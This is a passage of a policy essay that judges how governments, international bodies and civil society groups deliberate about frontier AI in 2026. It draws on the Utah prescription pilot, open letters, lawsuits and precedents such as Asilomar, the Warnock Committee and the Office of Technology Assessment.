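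Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The two presidents can commit their governments faster than any other two people, but an unwritten promise is hard to verify and easy to reinterpret. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

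The United Nations includes many more countries but has much less power. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks each year, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and civil society discuss the panel's findings. Its first meeting is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a summary, but the Dialogue cannot make rules. Military AI is also outside its scope, so it could not take up the promise that Bessent described.

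China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it around the Shanghai AI conference a year later. Under the 2025 proposal, it would share technology, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate rules. It can help governments that want to cooperate, but like most international organisations it cannot bind a country that has not agreed. Poorer countries may reasonably care more about access to AI than about the pace of its development, and the organisation gives them a place to say so. It would be a less natural place to propose limits on AI development, since China is promoting it partly as a way to spread the technology.

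The European Union is the main exception to the weakness of international bodies. Its member states have given the Commission power to fine companies and restrict their access to the market. This shows that states can hand over real authority, but it took decades of shared lawmaking, so there is little reason to expect them to do the same quickly for AI.

### Evidence of adaptation in Utah

Governments can also learn as they go. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew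 prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

This design postpones part of the decision until there is evidence. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, based on the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would be 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear in the pilot. The published stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, so Utah also needs a rule for what happens when errors appear.

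The pilot is good evidence that regulators can do more than say yes or no to a new technology, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models. A bad acne prescription usually harms one person, who can stop using the cream, while the first serious failure of a model that can break into computer networks may harm thousands of people. Regulators could still borrow the idea of stages, giving a new model first to a few vetted users, then to more, and requiring evidence before each step.

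### State capacity and liberty

Officials who test models from inside companies, or monitor thousands of AI prescriptions as they are issued, have more power than officials who read annual reports. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains why people should want some of that power and fear too much of it. The paper starts from the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people are free only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Very capable AI could push a country out of this corridor by making the state either too weak to enforce the law or too strong for society to restrain.

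A government that uses AI for surveillance and enforcement could become a "despotic Leviathan", able to watch more people with fewer officials. Clerks, police officers and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly, and a government that automates their work loses those checks. A government could instead become an "absent Leviathan" if companies and private groups gain powerful AI and it does not. Officials can then no longer understand or control what those groups do, and citizens have less reason to obey or trust the state.

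Bullock and colleagues identify three places where this could happen: officials' individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens influence government. They also give an example of why better technology does not automatically make a state more capable. A tax department used a model to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed the firms it flagged did not exist. But the department had no clear procedure for following up the warnings, and its response was slow and inconsistent. An AI regulator could have the same problem if its evaluators found a dangerous capability and nobody had decided in advance who should act on it.

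Their remedies include technical safeguards for privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, rules that can adapt and new forms of citizen participation. They rest on the principle that when a government gains more power over AI, other people should gain more power over the government. The June order failed this test because the Commerce Department used a strong power that neither Congress nor the public could properly examine. Leaving everything to voluntary promises would instead risk giving the government too little power over AI. The SAFE AI Act would give officials far more access to companies, so its sponsors should say as much about who will supervise the evaluators as about what the evaluators may inspect.

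### Verdicts on the six tests

| Test | Legislatures | Executives | Bodies between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pass | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
| Facts | Partly pass | Partly pass | Mostly fail |
| Dissent | Pass | Unclear | Partly pass |
| Representation | Pass for their own citizens | Partly pass | Pass for governments only |
| Time | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Effect | Fail in Congress, pass in some states | Pass | Mostly fail, except the EU |

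Congress does better than any company at considering options. Its members have formally proposed bans, charters, licences and limits on growth, though committees have not yet answered most of them in detail. The White House mainly considered how to secure models and who should have access to them. The international bodies can discuss a halt, but none has made it a main subject of negotiation.

Legislators can call witnesses and demand documents, but Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and could not quickly find out why the Commerce Department acted in June. The executive has better information from security agencies and companies' private briefings, but shares little of it. The UN panel can only summarise what researchers already know, which excludes most of what companies keep secret.

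Fiefia's victory and Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act suggest that Republicans can disagree with the White House on AI and keep their careers. Nobody outside the executive branch can see whether officials objected to the June order. UN diplomats can freely disagree with other countries, but seldom with their own governments.

Elected legislatures represent their citizens better than any other body considered so far, but they do not represent the foreigners who use the same models or are harmed by them. The June order, for example, applied to people based on their nationality, and most of them cannot vote in the United States. The UN includes nearly every country, but many of the governments there speak for people who did not freely elect them.

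Only executive branches act fast enough for questions about dangerous capabilities. Congress might act in time if it enacted broad powers early and left the details to a regulator, though the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would remove much of the benefit. For slower questions, such as taxes or the use of AI in schools, a legislature has time to deliberate properly.

The executive has had the clearest effect, because a single letter from it took two leading models offline worldwide. State laws have changed what companies must publish and report, while the federal bills have so far influenced only the debate. The US–China talks could have a larger effect than any of these if the two governments agree to written limits and let each other verify compliance.

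## Whether civil society can deliberate

Civil society here means organisations outside government and business, such as campaign groups, unions, universities, churches, professional bodies and much of the press. They cannot train or ban a frontier model, but they can propose things that companies and officials would rather not discuss. In 2026 their requests ranged from better economic research to a freeze on all more capable models. Sceptics doubt that these groups can deliberate, because they cannot inspect the models, often rely on donors with a stake in the outcome and mostly campaign for positions they already hold.

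### Access, money and mandates

Campaigners and academics rarely see unreleased models, training plans or full incident records, and government documents can be almost as hard to get. The White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models on 1 August. That month Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, requested information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to enforce the request, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group can hardly judge the rules without knowing what they are.

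Employees of AI companies may soon fund some of the outside scrutiny of those companies. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of them about to become very rich, were looking for charitable causes in July. A charity that takes their money may still give honest advice, but a halt, if it recommended one, could sharply reduce its donors' wealth. Public funding is one alternative. In September Canada and Germany gave CAN$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. LawZero now has to please two governments, but that may be better than depending on the companies it criticises.

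A narrow mandate is harder to fix with money. Staff at a children's charity know a lot about how chatbots can harm teenagers, but nobody pays them to weigh that harm against the benefit of faster drug research. Coalitions can bring such groups together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI, among others. These groups agree that humans should stay in charge of AI, but they would probably disagree about what to give up to ensure that.

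An open letter cannot settle that kind of disagreement, because a signatory cannot accept half of it or answer an objection. Marches and lawsuits have much the same limit. Any deliberation has to happen among the organisers beforehand, or among other people afterwards.

### "We Must Act Now"

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the best-known statement of the year. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on 13 July, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatures. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

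The text has four sentences. Its signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They mention large job losses and higher living standards as possible results. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to make it complement humans and benefit society.

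Economists could agree on the statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Someone who wants to tax automation and someone who only wants better retraining could both have signed the statement.

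John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution attacked the statement for telling policymakers to act before they knew what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had "steered" the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, answered such doubts by arguing that companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first. Cochrane's objection to the words "act now" is fair, but the signatories also asked for research, which is hardly premature. Each man's post contains more argument about what to do than the statement does.

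The American Economic Association could not have issued the statement, because its charter forbids it to commit members to a position on practical economic questions. The rule protects economists who disagree, but it also means that the profession's apparent view comes from whoever organises a letter.

Landemore objects that society benefits from the decisions in this text but takes no part in making them, and she asks who "we" are. One can reply that the organisers addressed the people best placed to act, and that many policymakers are elected. But whether AI should complement workers or replace them is partly a question about what people want from work. A warehouse worker with a bad back might prefer a machine that took over the whole job, if he also got a decent pension. Economists can estimate the cost of that pension, but they have no special authority on whether the worker should want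 it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that most need steering.

### The employees' petition

On 28 July employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says they were asking for neutral, government-backed checks so that every company could see that its rivals were slowing too.

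The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported them, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

The text had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). It had 1,224 a day later and 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). The total eventually passed 1,300. Most of the persuading must therefore have happened before publication, when outsiders could not follow it. The total also cannot be read as a poll of AI workers, because nobody has published how many saw the text and declined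 to sign.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the petition's drafting. The organisers separated preparing to slow down from actually doing so, said "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and did not spell out the full danger, so people with quite different fears could sign. Their differences show in the personal comments on the petition's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, humanity must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

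OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so their employees risked little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence that staff can oppose their employers. The petition did present the public with a practical option, and less than seven weeks later Amodei and Sam Altman were both calling for pacing. But Amodei had signed the petition himself, and the Hugging Face attack had caused widespread alarm, so it is hard to say how much the other signatures contributed.

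### Leaving the companies

Jacob Coxon went further than the petition. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that nobody should start the "endgame" of AI development from "a private company's Slack". He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. However, he considered present models low-risk and stayed at the company.

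Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That removes one reason to suspect him of hype. In the same account, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew.

His post drew more than 125 million views, but its qualifications reached fewer people. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* notes that the sentence about extinction was the one that spread. Coxon later told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Someone who had seen only the sentence about extinction would have missed this clarification, which matters a good deal when choosing between stopping today's models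 and limiting the next ones.

A month after Coxon left, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to do the same in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He admits that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake in whether they leave, since he founded LawZero and tells readers that it needs people like them.

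The economist Albert Hirschman described the difficulty in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and if those who care most leave first, the complaints stop. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week longer because its safety staff objected. If they had all resigned the month before, the company might have released it on schedule. Bengio could fairly answer that a week is very little. A researcher deciding whether to stay might ask whether their objections have ever changed a decision, and how important it was. Researchers who leave can speak more easily, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, perhaps within a year at the present rate of progress.

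### Asking a court to stop

On 12 November four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

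The nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health, create a public nuisance and violate the state's policy of protecting computers from intruders. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023, in a medical association's case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss as long as the spending was separate from the cost of suing, so the nonprofits plausibly have standing to sue.

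If the case goes ahead, they could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which no petition allows. A judge could examine what happened at Hugging Face, what the company knew beforehand and whether its precautions met a legal standard. The court is much less likely to order a freeze before trial. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring at Elon Musk's request, although she thought part of his case might have merit. Lovely explains in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that both the facts and the law must clearly favor the party asking for such an order.

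The proposed order would also be hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide whether a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking is "more capable". The order would bind only five companies, and a court cannot negotiate with China or set up a licensing agency. California judges may also decline unfair competition claims that would make them decide complex economic policy. In 2025, when a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state, OpenAI raised a similar defence, calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff replied in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Congress and the president had done nothing. That is a good reason to want Congress to act, but it does not make a judge better at designing AI policy.

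In a narrower request that is still pending, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that rules should cover the whole industry.

Plaintiffs have done better with questions that courts routinely decide. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) describes how a Minnesota court in May halted work on a data centre of more than 100 acres, intended for Google, while an environmental group challenged the city's review of the project. In October a federal judge let the civil rights organisation NAACP continue its suit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, although the Justice Department had tried to end it (International Business Times, *Trump Administration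 Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). Neither judge had to decide whether AI is dangerous. Such cases can delay the industry, but they concern pollution and permits, not the risks that worry the November plaintiffs.

Using a company's own warnings as evidence against it may also make executives less frank, when outsiders already know too little. The November plaintiffs, for example, quote Amodei and Musk on the possible end of civilisation.

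### Pope Leo's encyclical

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). He had signed it exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on labour in the industrial age, and in it he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Leo XIV (2026) writes that technology is not inherently evil but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

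Opus Dei's *"Magnifica Humanitas," Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Leo observes that some people compete for control of new technologies and others reflect on them, while most watch from afar and hope for the best. This resembles Landemore's complaint about the economists. Unlike the economists, Leo can address ordinary people through parishes and schools in almost every country, including many poor ones that have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. The Church also has no AI model to sell and no single-issue mandate.

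Church leaders have met Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", and Anthropic's Chris Olah spoke at the launch of Pope Leo's first encyclical, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). These contacts can teach bishops about AI, but they can also lend a company moral authority. The Vatican could reduce the second effect by publishing what the executives tell it.

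Catholics did not debate or vote on the encyclical, so it contributes to other people's deliberation more than it reflects the Church's own. Its influence will probably be slow, like that of *Rerum Novarum*, which Catholic unions and political parties drew on for decades. A letter on the dignity of work may still be useful in 2040, but it gives a regulator little help with a model due for release next month.

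### The arXiv cap

Scholars can only argue about papers that someone has had time to read. AI has made papers much easier to write, and the number of expert readers has not kept up. Submissions to arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, had been growing for years. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

The cap does not affect people who submit only one or two papers a month, however many of them there are. Co-authors can also avoid it by taking turns submitting. A large laboratory can do this more easily than a researcher who works alone, so the cap may restrict people with few colleagues the most.

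arXiv did choose a rule that it can easily reverse. But the cap counts papers and cannot tell a good one from a bad one. AI tools could take over part of the sorting, as proof checkers already do for some mathematics. For work on how AI affects employment or elections, people still have to judge which findings matter, and those findings are what an assembly or a parliament would need.

### Whom the public trusts

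Surveys offer some evidence about who people want in charge. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. In another survey Rose describes, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to deal with AI guardrails. Democrats and independents had particularly little trust in the federal government, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If Rose is right, the answers may change with the next president.

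Rose gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question, so this finding supports only a rough ranking. The wording matters because "independent expert" sounds appealing but doesn't identify anyone in particular. Respondents might answer differently about Korinek, a respected economist who is on leave at Anthropic, or about a safety researcher whose salary comes from an OpenAI employee's foundation. A more useful survey would name real organizations and include separate questions about whom people trust to supply the facts and whom they trust to decide.

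### Whether every group has to deliberate

It may be unfair to judge these groups one at a time. In a trial, each lawyer argues for one side and the jury weighs both. Some political theorists think democracies work similarly. *Deliberative Systems* (2012), edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge, asks how well a whole society deliberates, and allows that a partisan group can help by forcing others to answer it. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and reasoned debate, and notes that AI companies have funded research inspired by those ideas.

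The events of 2026 give this view some support. Employees asked for the means to slow down, and four nonprofits asked for a freeze. More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Cochrane asked governments not to steer at all. These proposals cover a range at least as wide as any that a company board or congressional committee has considered.

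But the groups only correct one another where they make different mistakes. A union that ignores biological weapons and a safety campaign that ignores wages can make up for each other's omissions, but no number of groups can make up for data that no outsider has. Some people also have no organisation to represent them, such as those in poor countries who will compete with AI for translation work. It is reasonable for campaign groups not to weigh every option, but only if somebody else hears all their demands together, compares them and decides. In the United States that would normally be Congress.

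### Verdict on each test

Civil society as a whole meets the standard for considering different options, though most of its members would not meet it alone, because few campaigners publish the best case for a policy they oppose.

Civil society lacks the facts it needs to deliberate. The press is best at getting them, since reporters revealed both the NSA's request about cryptography and the argument over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But reporters depend on what insiders choose to tell them.

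Civil society meets the standard for dissent between organisations, because groups disagree with one another freely. It is less clear whether people can dissent within their own organisation. Tenure protects a professor who doubts the case for pacing, but a pause campaign employee who came to the same view might have to find another job.

Civil society partly passes the test of representation, mostly because of unions. Union members elect leaders and vote on contracts, as actors did in 2023 when they approved rules requiring consent for digital replicas. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the people who sign open letters represent just themselves.

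Statements and resignations easily meet the time test, but lawsuits usually don't. The NAACP filed its turbine case in April, and six months later the court was still deciding whether the case could continue.

Civil society mostly fails to affect outcomes when it acts alone. Its clearest success in 2026, stopping construction at one site in Minnesota, required a judge.

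## Choosing between reforming existing institutions and founding new ones

No company, government or campaign group passes all six tests on its own. Someone who wants better deliberation about AI can reform an existing body, add a new one beside it, or replace it. Congress, for example, could give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, the power to license models. It could found a separate commission to issue licences and leave testing to CAISI. Or it could close CAISI and transfer its staff and budget to the new commission.

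Five criteria bear on the choice, and a design that does well on one often does badly on another.

| Criterion | Question to ask | What usually does best |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon could the body make its first decision? | Repair, if existing law already covers the question |
| Legitimacy | Would the losers accept its right to decide? | Repair of an elected body, or a new body that elected politicians create |
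| Expertise | Can its staff check what companies tell them? | A new body, which can hire specialists on its own terms |
| Durability | Would it survive a change of government or an unpopular finding? | Repair, since old bodies have allies, budgets and habits |
| Capture | Could the people it judges come to control it? | Replacement, if they already control the old body |

Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that founding a specialised body may take less time and political goodwill than restructuring an existing one. But new bodies soon become hard to change too, and governments tend to respond to a crisis with whatever institutions they already have. The design of an AI regulator founded now will therefore partly determine what tools a government has in an emergency in 2030.

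### Asilomar, 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers to put off some of the riskier experiments with it until an international conference could discuss them. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

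The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Apart from the press, nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers. They discussed the conditions under which the research should go ahead, and hardly discussed whether it should. Small groups drafted proposals beforehand, the organisers wrote a provisional statement on the third day, and the participants amended it and voted by show of hands. Almost everyone agreed that most experiments could proceed if researchers matched their precautions to the risk, for example by using sealed laboratories or bacteria that were unlikely to spread to humans.

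The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, issued guidelines based largely on these discussions in June 1976, only 16 months after the conference. The guidelines worked because the NIH already existed and could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. Frontier AI companies do not depend on government grants, so a similar agreement among them would have no such enforcer.

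The narrow agenda made agreement possible, but its weakness was that it excluded the most dangerous use of the technology. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that the technology might be the most potent yet for biological warfare, and then ruled the subject out of discussion. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. Berg replaced this with a statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA, as Cobb recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). The organisers had a fair reason for the omission, since a treaty against biological weapons was about to come into force and they had only four days.

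Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself, and the best-organised critics were absent. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that such decisions needed public participation. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how the public became involved the next year in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard planned a laboratory for the research, and the mayor held hearings. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board accepted the research but asked for stricter rules than the NIH's, and the council then banned the highest-risk category. David Baltimore complained that the city now forbade experiments that the NIH allowed.

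Residents asked questions that few molecular biologists would have thought of. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, the city's inquiry found that some nearby buildings had century-old wooden sewer pipes that leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site. It had preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns partly because the political battle there was over and the rules were known, so the public deliberation that had delayed scientists in 1976 saved the company time.

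The local rules were fragile, though. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed them while passing another ordinance, and by the spring of 1979 the committee that enforced them had lost too many members to function. Biogen's application prompted the city to revive both. Researchers could also work elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, ran important cloning experiments in Britain because he feared delay at home.

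*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two of Asilomar's organisers, describes the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that scientists who govern themselves gain autonomy in the short term but provoke distrust later. What happened in Cambridge partly supports both views, but the second is more useful as a warning to AI companies, whose leaders agreed on pacing among themselves within hours.

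### The Warnock Committee, 1982 to 1984

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards for the new techniques, taking into account their social, ethical and legal implications. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and people from social work, but only one specialist in early embryos, the biologist Anne McLaren. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, the committee was free to recommend a ban.

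The Warnock committee reported in July 1984. Its best-known recommendation was that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15 the "primitive streak" appears, the first visible sign of the body's axis, and after that an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. This gave the committee a defensible reason for putting the limit there, though it did not prove that an embryo deserves protection from that day on. Because the limit is a number of days, it is also easy to tell whether a laboratory has crossed it.

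Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The committee printed their dissents with its report, so Parliament could read the best case against the majority. No frontier AI company has published as good a record of disagreement about a release.

In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. With no law in place, medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority. In 1990, after more argument and a general election, the Commons backed the research by 364 votes to 193 and wrote the 14-day limit into law. The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began work in 1991 with a lay chair, as the committee had recommended. The process took nine years, about 14 times the April–December interval used in the time test.

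Many other countries copied the 14-day limit, and it lasted for more than three decades in Britain. The committee deserves much of the credit, but luck helped. Until 2016 no scientist had kept a human embryo alive in a dish for anything close to 14 days, so the rule barely restricted research while people got used to it. A limit on AI research would cost companies money from the first day, so they would have an immediate reason to attack it.

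### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment because the executive branch had most of the technical experts and members wanted some of their own. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. Its staff, which eventually reached about 200, studied the possible effects of technologies and how Congress could respond. For each large study, the staff gathered a panel of outside experts and interested parties.

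The Office published about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to the electronic monitoring of office workers. It usually set out several options and their consequences without recommending one. This kept it useful to both parties but makes its influence hard to trace. In 1983, for example, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress passed a law that stopped most private employers from doing so. The report was probably one of several influences on that law.

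Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with its own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said that other agencies did similar work and that its reports came too late, since a full assessment often took 18 months or more. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan. The Office closed in September 1995.

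The complaint about speed had some merit, and it would have more now, because 18 months is about 2.3 times the April–December interval. But the Office's main weakness was political. An adviser that never takes sides may have few defenders when budgets are tight. The Office's work helped Congress as a whole, so no single member lost much by closing it. A new analytical body for AI would be safer with a budget guaranteed for several years, or with a task that a committee depends on, such as reporting on each frontier bill before a vote.

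Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the Office by funding it. This would be quicker than founding a new institution and would avoid an argument about the mandate. It is unclear whether the reopened Office could write faster, but a 20-page answer within a month would often help a committee more than a 300-page assessment after two years.

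### Investing in institutions

Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, want Congress to rebuild that analytical capacity as part of a much larger programme. They call it "reverse alignment", by which they mean creating and redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share the gains. The programme includes permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions, legal models that help citizens challenge officials, job credentials that workers can carry between states, and staff exchanges between government and laboratories. They do not estimate the cost, but say that society spends only a tiny fraction as much on such things as on making AI more capable.

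Weyl and colleagues support this with five precedents: the American reforms of the Progressive Era, the 1944 Bretton Woods conference on the world economy, the ARPANET computer network, India's digital identity and payment systems, and Taiwan's online consultations. They say they chose successful adjustments, so the examples can illustrate what success looked like but not how often large investments in institutions succeed. Estimating that would require listing the bodies and projects that people started in response to new technologies or crises, whatever became of them, and counting the successes. The list would include the League of Nations, the Office of Technology Assessment, and the "smart cities" of the 2010s, which Weyl and colleagues themselves describe as mostly disappointing.

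The precedents are more mixed than the summary suggests. The planners of the postwar economy wanted an international trade organisation alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The US Congress never approved its charter, and a provisional agreement on tariffs performed much of its intended role for 47 years. The fixed exchange rates agreed in 1944 collapsed in the early 1970s. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that failures of India's biometric system have denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest people. These precedents suggest spreading the money over several small bodies and closing the ones that fail, though they do not refute the case for investment.

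Time is a bigger difficulty, since the Progressive reforms took about three decades and Bretton Woods followed a depression and a world war. Weyl and colleagues also say little about whether anyone should build more capable AI. Their proposals are about preparing society to receive the technology, which is a narrower task than deciding whether to build it. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and Evans does research at Google as well as at the University of Chicago, though these affiliations don't make the proposals wrong.

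### Choices for a founder

Stix is more practical. She distinguishes four jobs that a new AI body might do:

- A coordinator helps existing bodies share work and avoid conflicting rules.
- An analyser gathers evidence and finds gaps, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.
- A developer turns evidence into proposals that governments are likely to adopt, as the Warnock Committee did.
- An investigator checks whether companies or officials follow the rules, as Britain's embryo authority does.

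An institution's risks depend on its job. A coordinator with many members may spend its time on procedure. If the people who commission an analyser also frame its questions and supply its data, they can shape its findings without lying. A developer needs a mandate longer than one electoral term. Several countries appointed government commissioners for future generations for this reason, but Stix notes that most did not last. An investigator's success depends above all on whether it can legally demand internal documents or must rely on the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

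A founder must also choose the members and staff. A body with a few like-minded countries can start quickly, but it may impose their preferences on others who had no part in writing the rules. Stix proposes giving any AI body its own computing power and engineers. Officials who cannot run a test have to ask a company what is technically possible, and the company may give the answer that suits it. This has become more important since her paper appeared in 2021, because testing a frontier model now takes far more computing power and skill.

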